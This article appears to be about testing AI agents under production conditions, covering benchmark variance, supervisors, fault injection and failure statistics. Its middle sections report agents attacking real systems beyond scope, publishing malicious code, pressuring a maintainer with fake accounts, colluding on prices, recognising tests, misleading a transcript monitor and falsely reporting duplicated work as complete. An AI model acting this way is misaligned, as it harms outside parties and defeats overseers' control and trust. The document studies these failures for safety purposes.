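The 2025 scores are out of date. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists 97.0% for Browser Use Cloud, 93.0% for GPT-5.4 and 90.5% for a system named ABP with Claude Opus 4.6. This is large progress, but the order at the top is uncertain because the developers used different judges. Browser Use got its 97% with a judge it built, and its own chart gives ABP 86% instead of 90.5%. The OSU NLP Group, which created the benchmark, asks for a specific judge model and now also offers human grading through an outside service.

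The harness makes a difference here too. In the Princeton project *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 scored 42.3% with the SeeAct web harness. The leaderboard page *Online Mind2Web* also lists it at 32.0%, evidently with Browser-Use, the only other harness in the comparison. Each score comes from a single run, so luck may explain some of the difference.

Running conditions have the clearest effect when a site blocks the agent. Xue and colleagues had left out sites with strong bot protection, but *Back to Basics* (2026) found that nine of the remaining sites blocked the network used for its tests. Bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from one address, so the researchers waited two minutes between visits to the same site.

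The team also removed blocked, impossible and outdated tasks from WebVoyager. One agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536. That 9-point difference combines the effects of blocked sites and expired dates. Expired dates are easier to fix, and the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of WebVoyager in which about 50 tasks have new dates.

An agent being tried out on a laptop sends a few requests from a home or office connection. On a server, it may send hundreds a day from one address, possibly shared with other bots, and websites may start blocking it in its second week. Browser Use compares its competitors on "stealth" as well as accuracy, which suggests that its customers pay partly to avoid these blocks.

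The REAL benchmark avoids the problems of live websites by running its 112 tasks on 11 replicas of well-known web applications, so every agent starts from the same state and no site blocks it. The best way to measure the effect of live conditions would be to give one agent the same tasks on a replica and on the original site, with the same grader.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a business for a long time without losing track. In the second version, the agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, placing orders, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI, the score is the average of five runs.

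According to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a small real shop in a San Francisco office in Project Vend, which began in mid-2025. Futurism reports that the AI running a similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was doing much better in the simulation and had beaten GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

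The real and simulated shops used different models, so the results don't show that real shops are harder. They also don't show that Claude could now run the kiosk. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, but the PlayStation and the fish look more like requests from people in the office. Each real shop was run only once, and a second attempt might have ended differently. A fair comparison would use the same model and starting money in both settings, and several shops.

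The grading also differs. In a version where several agents compete, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating their prices by email, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The simulation counts a high balance as success, but a real shop owner whose agent agreed on prices with competitors could face legal action.

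Andon Labs has made the simulation more realistic by adding problems from its real deployments, such as delayed deliveries. This is a good way to use a failed deployment, because later models can be tested on the same problems many times at little cost.

### Comparable scores or realistic limits

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is better than its predecessors for comparing models, but less informative about what happens when an agent reaches its resource limits. A comparison needs limits that neither model will reach, because otherwise the score partly measures the limits. But someone about to run an agent in a 4 GB container with a 30-minute deadline needs to know what happens when it reaches them.

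Two agents might both solve the bn-fit-modify task, one by installing large packages and the other with the standard library. They get the same score when memory is generous, but the first could fail every night in a small container.

Other improvements to benchmarks have a similar drawback. Pinning a package's version makes a task repeatable, but an agent that runs for months will encounter new versions. Removing sites that block the tester makes scores fairer, though the owner's agent may need one of those sites.

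Giving a single agent more memory and time is usually cheap and probably the best answer, but it gets expensive with many agents on one machine. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if each agent reserves enough memory for its peak, 128 GB has room for only 32 to 64 agents, while most of the processor capacity sits idle. An operator paying for that machine has a strong reason to set lower limits. More memory also won't help with a bot check or a report due at six in the morning.

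An eight-hour limit gives a slow agent time to finish, but a confused agent that nobody is supervising can use that time to change more files. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, agents that were repairing the wrong problem kept going for a median of 21 more steps, while successful recoveries took a median of five.

Restoring strict limits to the public benchmark wouldn't solve this. The original limits in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were based on the task authors' own resource use, and some were too tight even for the reference solution. Any single strict setting would suit a few deployments and give misleading results for the rest.

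Publishing scores at several limits would serve both groups better. Buchanan and colleagues plotted how many tasks each agent had solved as its time allowance grew. GLM-5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2 both scored well, but the GPT-5.4 agent needed a much larger allowance and more tokens. An owner with a 30-minute deadline could use those curves to choose between them, but the final scores alone would not be enough. The long runs were expensive, so the researchers could afford them for only some of the agents.

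## How observation changes the result: debuggers, human bystanders and models that recognise a test

Developers test an agent by watching it, at a terminal or through logs and grading scripts, and watching can change the result. A debugger or an extra log line changes a program's timing. A person at the keyboard answers the agent's questions. A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better or worse as a result.

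### Instruments that change the timing

A heisenbug is a software fault that disappears or changes when someone tries to observe it. The name is a pun on the physicist Werner Heisenberg. A common cause is the probe effect, in which the tool used to look for a fault changes the program's timing enough to hide it.

Suppose a harness has two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time within one process. When the agent starts a background command, one thread writes the command's id to a file. The other waits 5 milliseconds and then reads the file, without checking that the first has finished. On the developer's laptop the write takes 2 milliseconds. Under launchd, which throttles disk use by default, it takes 8. The developer then adds a log line to the reading thread, which delays the read by 6 milliseconds:

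| Where the harness runs | Id written after | File read after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 2 ms | 5 ms | Works |
| launchd | 8 ms | 5 ms | No id found |
| launchd, with the log line | 8 ms | 11 ms | Works |

The log line was supposed to show what the reading thread finds, but it makes the fault disappear until the developer removes it. If the developer had put the same line before the write, the harness would have failed in the terminal too, so a probe can also expose a fault. The proper repair is to make the reading thread wait until the other thread signals that the id is ready. A longer fixed delay would only hide the problem until the harness ran on a slower disk.

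A person can act as a probe in the same way. If an agent starts a web server and then asks permission to send it a request, the developer may take four seconds to press a key, which gives the server time to start. A headless run with automatic approval sends the request much sooner, and the request may fail because the server isn't listening yet.

Most faults that appear under a supervisor aren't heisenbugs in this sense. For example, a job that the supervisor starts with a short `PATH` fails every time, but works when someone runs it from a terminal to investigate. Recreating the condition reliably reproduces a fault like this, whereas a timing fault may take hundreds of attempts to reproduce.

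### How many faults depend on running conditions

Estimates of how common such faults are range from under a fifth to nearly all. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, examined error logs from the print spooler of Tandem, a company that made fault-tolerant computers. The spooler ran as pairs of processes, and if one process hit a fault and stopped, its partner retried the work. The partner succeeded in 131 of 132 cases, and Gray called those faults heisenbugs. The remaining fault, which also stopped the partner, was a "Bohrbug", a fault that recurs under the same input.

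Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used bug reports and source code to classify 139 faults in the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. Between 72% and 87% of each program's faults did not depend on the operating environment. Only 5% to 14% depended on conditions, such as timing, that would probably be gone on a second attempt.

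In *An Empirical Investigation of Fault Types in Space Mission System Software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) studied 520 faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. They called a fault a "Mandelbug" if its trigger was complicated, such as a particular order of events, or if there was a long delay between the cause and the failure.

| Study | Sample | What counted as dependent on conditions | Share |
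|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 132 faults in spooler logs | A second attempt succeeded | 99% |
| Chandra and Chen | 139 reported bugs in three programs | The fault needed some condition in the environment | 13% to 28% |
| Grottke and colleagues | 520 faults in 18 missions | The fault had a complex trigger or a delayed effect | 36.5% |

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Gray counted failures in a mature product at customers' sites. Testing had already removed most of the faults that recur every time, and one remaining timing fault could appear in the logs repeatedly. Chandra and Chen counted each bug once and relied on reports from users, who find it much easier to report a crash they can reproduce.

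The definitions differ too. A full disk would stop Tandem's second process as well as its first, so Gray would class the fault as a Bohrbug, but Chandra and Chen would class it as environment-dependent. The definition used for the space missions is broader than either because it includes faults that build up with running time, such as memory leaks. These faults made up 4.4% of the sample.

None of these studies included an AI agent. A new agent that few people have run unattended probably resembles Chandra and Chen's sample more than Gray's, because its simple faults haven't been fixed yet. Chandra and Chen's narrower figure is also a rough guide to how much to expect from a supervisor's restart policy, since a restart is a second attempt in the same environment and can fix a timing fault but not a missing key.

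### People who rescue the agent

A person at the terminal also fixes problems the test was supposed to find, often without noticing. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers restarted scheduled jobs that had not run, and a developer does something similar by typing "the notes are in the other folder". The agent then finishes the task, and the developer remembers the run as a success.

Permission prompts are the easiest kind of help to count. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of them. Some approvals are surely automatic, but if refusals were spread evenly, a task with 20 prompts would have a 77% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.93²⁰). Refusals probably cluster in certain tasks, so the real chance is lower. Still, someone who tests an agent with prompts on and then schedules it with prompts off has removed a check that was changing some of the results.

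Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that reviews each proposed action. If the classifier denies three actions in a row, Claude Code prompts the user for approval. In a headless run there is no user to respond, so Claude Code ends the session. This is safer than waiting indefinitely or proceeding without approval, but a task that needed one human decision at a terminal will remain unfinished under a process supervisor.

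*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Each model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no human sent a message during them.

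Two of the incidents began with an ordinary lifecycle fault. In one, someone had configured the target machine to run for only 24 hours, and it shut down automatically while an internal research model was still working on it. The model searched for the missing machine, reached the public internet and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company.

In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but an error in the harness made the abort command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it kept working and gained administrator access to an outsider's machine. Anyone watching the terminal could have ended the run after the first attempt to abort.

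Letting the model end the task can replace some of that supervision. Anthropic's researchers replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In every replay that started where the target had disappeared, the model quit within four turns. In replays that started later, when it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

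The researchers also tested a human interruption in the incident that involved Claude Mythos 5. They inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between that message and a harmful action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

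A developer who is watching an agent can step in with an instruction at exactly the right moment. In a scheduled job, the same instruction is at the start of the history, possibly a thousand turns back, so it may have much less effect.

What the person writes also matters. When Mythos 5 wrote that its actions might harm someone, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or narrowed its actions in 7% of cases and retracted the statement in 56%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better to a specific challenge. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access a real company's system. When asked who had granted it, the model always answered that nobody had.

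### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish it from simulation awareness, the recognition that the surroundings are artificial. A model may correctly conclude that a company's network is a replica without suspecting that the test is about its own conduct.

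A model that suspects it is in a test can distort the result in either direction. If it breaks rules because it thinks nobody real can be hurt, a simulated test overestimates how often it would break them in deployment. The test underestimates that rate if the model follows rules because it suspects its conduct is being tested. Researchers look for both beliefs by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and by asking it questions. Neither method is fully reliable, because a model may not write down or report everything that influences it.

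The way a question is asked can also change a model's answer, much as adding a log line can change a program's timing. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

### Real systems that the model called simulated

Mythos 5's incident was the most serious of the four. The model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials during the installation, and the model used them to get into the database of the company that owned it. Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was a simulation.

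In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the exercise. If so, the behaviour would be an effect of the test and would disappear in ordinary use. By September the company had withdrawn that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

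The revision rests partly on a comparison of how the model judged the same evidence in and out of context. The researchers showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real after only 1% of its actions. It attributed the results to the simulation after 72% and ignored the question after the rest. So the model could recognise the evidence, but something about the task kept it from doing so.

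### A replay in which the target was real

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. They had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*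 (2026).

The model had called the maintainer a "persona", so Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it would stop if it knew the maintainer was real. They summarised the history up to the point just before the model submitted the code. In the summary, they replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet connection was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its tool calls. Separately, they asked it what it thought about the target.

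With about four statements added to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

These samples are small, but the 95% Wilson intervals (87% to 100%, and 4% to 30%) are far apart. The prohibition therefore made a large difference, although the facts about the target had made none. The agent still ignored an explicit prohibition in one run out of eight, which an owner would probably not accept.

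Six of the seven models the researchers compared, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

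The replay is also limited because every run began partway through an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned. The results show how models continue such a plan but don't measure how often they would start one.

### Artificial surroundings or an overriding task

Models may have behaved worse in these incidents because they thought the situation was artificial. If so, an agent that is careless in a sandbox might be careful with a real customer database. Or models may pursue the task whatever they believe, and "this is simulated" may be mostly something they write along the way.

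Several results support the first reading. In Anthropic's later simulated exercises, every run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful also contained reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. In 24% of those runs, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

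The research model provides more direct evidence because the researchers could change what it wrote about its surroundings and leave the rest of the run alone. In the original run, it stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten turns 5.5% of the time. The rate rose to 100% when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and to 14% with a neutral opening. It fell to 0% with a statement that the internet was simulated. The model's belief about whether its environment was real seems to affect whether it backs off, although a sentence placed in its own reasoning might work partly as an instruction.

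The second reading fits Mythos 5's original run better. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% with stronger signs of a real system, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In UK AISI's replays, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

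Opus 4.7 fits neither reading well. It had mistaken a real company for the fictional one in its exercise because the names were almost identical. It knew that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. Anthropic changed the evidence in replays of this run:

| What the researchers added | Replays with actions on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
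| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An operator's message prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission changed the model's behaviour, while more proof that the company was real hardly affected it, since the model already treated the company as real. After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read pages or data.

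One result for Mythos 5 appears to contradict UK AISI's. When Anthropic added a single line to the latest tool output, stating decisively that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays. In UK AISI's replays, 16 statements in the summary had no effect. The difference may be due to position, since Anthropic's line came immediately before the decision, while a summary, like the scope reminder, gets further back with every turn. It may also be due to the stage of the attack, which differed between the two tests. Neither team tested these explanations against each other.

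The evidence favours the second reading for Mythos 5, though the model's stated belief tends to be whichever one lets it continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated, and found no comparable ones for treating the maintainer as real. They call this "motivated reasoning". Anthropic found a similar bias but no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state showed only weak signs of hidden doubt.

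This would also explain why agents act against their beliefs in some replays and not in others. An agent can argue for continuing when the evidence is ambiguous, but a blunt statement just before the action leaves little room for that. An owner can't rely on production seeming real enough to make an agent careful, but a clear refusal from the system it is trying to enter may help.

### Production can look like a test

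Models also mistake real work for a simulation outside cybersecurity exercises. OpenAI has reported signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. If that rate applied to each run, a service handling 500 tasks a day would have about four in which the agent thought it was in a simulation.

Some clues that models use to recognise a test are ordinary features of a working system. When UK AISI asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer, in 90% of its answers it treated an instruction file for AI coding assistants as a sign of a planted character, although many real projects contain one. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. A scheduled agent in a nearly empty container, with a generic machine name and no user present, could easily find more such clues than the same agent on a developer's cluttered laptop, but nobody in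 these investigations measured that difference.

Training may contribute. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulated, so an unsure model may lean towards assuming it is in a simulation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was fake. It was right, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell fake systems from real ones.

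### What simulated tests can measure

After the incidents, both organisations built simulated exercises to find out how often models would start such attacks themselves. UK AISI's test had 100 scenarios, and its main measure was whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person. These are the results for four Claude models that both organisations tested:

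| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (UK AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 did worst of the four in both tests, but the results for the newer models differ greatly. The broader definition explains part of the gap. In UK AISI's test, for example, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, far more often than it reached the final stage. It also ran out of context before the end in 153 of 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. Anthropic's figures may be too high, because the model that played the environment tried to provoke bad behaviour.

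The reasons models gave for holding back are as informative as the rates. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did when they held back. A model that stopped because it couldn't register an account may go further in deployment if registering is easier there or someone has already logged it in.

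The improvement in newer Claude models could also be an observer effect. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct, while later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement reflects better conduct and how much reflects better recognition of tests.

GPT-6 Astra has the opposite problem. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol stated this in 24% of runs, and the other models in under 10%. Astra might or might not behave better with real tools, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident. They still argue that harmful conduct is important evidence even when a model calls its surroundings simulated. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 said the same of real systems. The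 rates are harder to interpret when a model recognises the test, and evaluations built from production traffic are one attempt to make tests less recognisable.

### Monitors that believe the model

Another model often monitors an unattended agent in place of a person, and the agent's reasoning can influence that monitor too. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on Mythos 5's incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to conclude that no harm was being done. When the monitor was given only the messages, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

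Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't work in every case. In the research model's incident, the monitor relied on the model's description, in its reasoning, of the harm it had caused, and would probably have missed the attack without it. Running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without would cover both cases, at roughly twice the cost.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because its run looked much like a normal exercise. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block and was usually blocked again.

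UK AISI found its own incident when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The discovery did not rely on anything the models had written.

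## Testing an agent in the conditions it will run in

To find faults that appear only under a supervisor, a tester has to let the supervisor start the agent, interrupt the agent's work, and check what actually changed. The interruptions deserve most of the effort. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected public reports of people using the recovery features of 38 coding agents and agent runtimes. Only 19 of the 128 reports described a full recovery. Resuming from a saved checkpoint fully recovered the run in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did so in 1 of 15. Most of the reports are GitHub issues, which people usually open when something breaks, so these figures aren't failure rates.

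For example, an agent might read project notes at two every morning and open a ticket for each overdue item. In production, it will run under its own account in a container with 4 GB of memory. The tester gives it a copy of the notes and a test copy of the ticket system, and keeps everything else the same as in production.

### Start it the way production will

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends writing down a claim before causing any fault. The claim names the fault, what the system should protect, how the agent should continue, and which measurements determine whether it passed. For the notes agent, the claim could be: "If SIGKILL ends the process while it is opening a ticket, the next run finishes the list, and the ticket system contains exactly one ticket per overdue item." Without such a claim, a tester might pass any agent that restarts, even if it opened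 the same ticket twice.

The tester then installs the production image and settings and lets the supervisor start the agent. Starting it from a terminal would give it a longer PATH and a person to answer its questions. The first run has no injected faults and serves as the baseline for later runs.

Reading the configuration before testing can save time. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) compares the documentation of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, with that of Docker and Kubernetes, and derives 14 guarantees that a deployment has to provide. One concerns shutdown. LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish after SIGTERM, but Docker sends SIGKILL after 10 seconds by default. All eight deployments that the researchers could check kept the 10-second default.

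The researchers then ran 12 systems to find out whether faults predicted from the code occurred. Of 16 predicted violations, 14 led to failures. The other two didn't because the container image included safeguards not visible in the repository. Reading the configuration is therefore a good way to choose what to test, but it can't replace testing.

### Stop, kill, restart and replace it

Restarting a container and replacing it need separate tests. Unlike Kubernetes, Docker keeps a container's own files through a restart and discards them only when the container is replaced. Two of the systems that Mastouri and colleagues ran kept every test conversation after a restart and lost them all after a replacement. Of 265 open-source systems that need to keep state, 37.4% would lose it on a restart and 41.5% on a replacement, according to their code and settings.

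A system can save an agent's state and still fail to continue its work after an interruption. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no mechanism to resume an interrupted run. One system saved the completed steps but left the run marked "in progress" indefinitely.

Docker treats `docker kill` as a deliberate stop and doesn't apply its restart policy, so the researchers imitated a crash by sending SIGKILL directly to the server process. To keep a run in progress until the interruption, they routed model requests through a proxy that could delay a reply by up to 60 seconds. They also used the proxy's log to check whether earlier messages still reached the model after a restart, which is more reliable than judging from the model's answer.

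Jarmak adds two tests that are easy to forget. One kills the agent several times during the same run, because leftover locks or growing queues can make the third recovery worse than the first. The other installs an update while a session is active, because the new version may be unable to read the old session's state.

### Kill it between an action and its record

The most revealing moment for a kill is after an outside service has carried out an action but before the harness has saved the result. Jarmak lists five points at which to kill the process. This is how they apply to opening a ticket:

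| When the kill happens | Does the ticket exist? | What the harness has on record | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | No | Nothing sent | Open the ticket |
| After the request, before the service acts | Not yet | Sent, no result | Find out, then retry safely |
| After the service acts, before its reply arrives | Yes | Sent, no result | Find the existing ticket |
| After the reply, before the harness saves it | Yes | Sent, no result | Find the existing ticket |
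| After the harness saves the result | Yes | Done | Go on to the next item |

A restarted harness cannot tell the three middle cases apart on its own, so it needs either information from the ticket system or a way to repeat the request harmlessly. An idempotency key makes the repeat harmless. It is a label that stays the same when a client retries a request, so the service can recognise the repeat and return the first result.

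Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested crash recovery with 200 pairs of crashes and replays. Each of three simple set-ups repeated the action in 117 cases. The full set-up, which recorded each action in advance, used stable keys and checked the target after a crash, never repeated one. With only the target check turned off, the system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes known to have come after an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full set-up handled only about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

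Sometimes a program should report failure. Jarmak killed two versions of a program just after each had requested a code merge. The simple version requested the merge again and reported success. The guarded version made no second request, alerted a person and marked the job as failed. A test that rewarded completion would have scored the simple version higher, even though it behaved worse.

The test itself also needs checking. Killing the agent after about two seconds interrupts whatever it happens to be doing. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) describes a better method. The program pauses at one of five named points, signals that it is ready, and only then receives SIGKILL. A trial passes only if SIGKILL ended the process and the recovered result matches a clean build. A deliberately naive version of the agent that starts again from the first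 step also helps check the test. If that version creates no duplicates, either the kill is in the wrong place or the test isn't recording real effects.

### Make it wait

An idle test should last longer than every relevant timeout, including those for logins, caches and network connections. The tester then sends at least two messages, because the fault in Claude Code's idle sessions couldn't appear in the first reply. A compaction test needs a full-size copy of the input and several rounds at the normal token limit. Jarmak recommends injecting faults before and after the history becomes too long.

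To test how an agent handles unanswered questions, the tester leaves every approval request open overnight and restarts the agent while one is pending. The agent should take no unapproved action, and the request should still be there in the morning. Mastouri and colleagues could assess 56 systems that pause for human input, and 23 would lose the paused run on a restart.

Credentials should expire partway through a task, after the agent has used them successfully. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, come closest to testing this. They gave four models tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and prepared a fault for each of 2,100 runs. Every task had another route to the answer. These are the results for three of the nine faults:

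| Fault | Correct answer | Made-up or wrong answer | Admitted failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service requires a login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| The system refuses access to a file | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| The tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

A service that responds to an expired login by returning only its public records could mislead an agent more than one that returns an error, because the incomplete answer looks normal. In these runs, the login fault began with the agent's first call to the affected resource, so they don't cover a credential that had worked an hour earlier. The tester should also check whether the agent looked for another credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

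### Check the results without asking the agent

Before and after each run, the tester records the running processes, open ports, files, scheduled jobs and contents of the test services. Comparing the two records would reveal an orphaned web server or a duplicate ticket. Repeating the check an hour later can catch a background loop or scheduled job that the agent left behind.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a record of the actions it completed. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live*, ran 25,930 test episodes in six simulated services and graded them from a record of every completed action. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Automatic graders can also miss duplicated actions. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites evidence that the scorer of a widely used customer-service benchmark accepts a duplicated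 refund.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose a fault occurs on average once per 1,000 session-hours and is equally likely at any moment. The chance of seeing it at least once in *t* hours is

P = 1 − e^(−*t*/1000)

A test of 500 ten-minute tasks lasts 83 hours and has an 8% chance of revealing the fault. For a 95% chance, e^(−*t*/1000) has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3,000 hours. That is 18,000 ten-minute tasks, or 125 days for one agent.

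Thirty agents running in parallel could complete a combined 3,000 hours in just over four days, but this is a valid substitute for a longer run only if the fault is equally likely in a new session and an old one. If a memory leak kills the process on its tenth day, all thirty four-day runs will pass.

The chance of a failure in one run is the chance that its triggering condition occurs, multiplied by the chance that the agent fails when it does. If the condition never occurs in the test, repeating the test won't reveal the failure. For example, ten-minute tasks can't reveal a fault that appears only after an hour of idle time.

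Creating a rare condition on purpose makes the test much shorter. Suppose an agent loses a ticket half the time when a restart interrupts it, but only one session in 1,000 includes such a restart. A tester would have to run about 6,000 ordinary sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while five deliberate restarts would give a 97% chance.

Even when no failure appears, the true rate may be well above zero. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

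(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. With only five clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 60%, while the exact limit is 45%.

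An agent that completes 500 test tasks without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.6% per task, at 95% confidence. For faults that depend on running time, the upper limit on failures per hour is 3 divided by the number of hours tested. After 83 hours without a failure, an agent could still fail as often as once every 28 hours, which is almost daily if it runs continuously.

The rule also assumes independent runs. Xu's 200 pairs without a duplicate would give a limit of 1.5%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the whole study reused 96 recorded model responses containing only 42 different proposed actions.

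### Fault-injection benchmarks

Fault injection means causing faults deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that this is useful because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Most agent benchmarks that use fault injection put the faults in tool replies, which covers much of the environment condition but leaves out the supervisor.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) ran 1,280 episodes with two older models and added timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies or changed data formats to some of the episodes. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be chance, but the results give no reason to expect reflection to fix infrastructure problems. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) similarly found that the larger of two models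 was no better at coping with faults in its tool servers.

Tests should delay some requests as well as drop replies, because a test that only drops replies would make a strong model look safer than it is. In Li's experiments, the strongest models checked whether an action had happened before retrying it. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when the service had acted but its reply was lost. The rate was 56% when the original request was still on its way, because the check found nothing. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

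An agent may also never encounter an injected fault. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Counting these runs as recoveries would overstate the agent's recovery rate.

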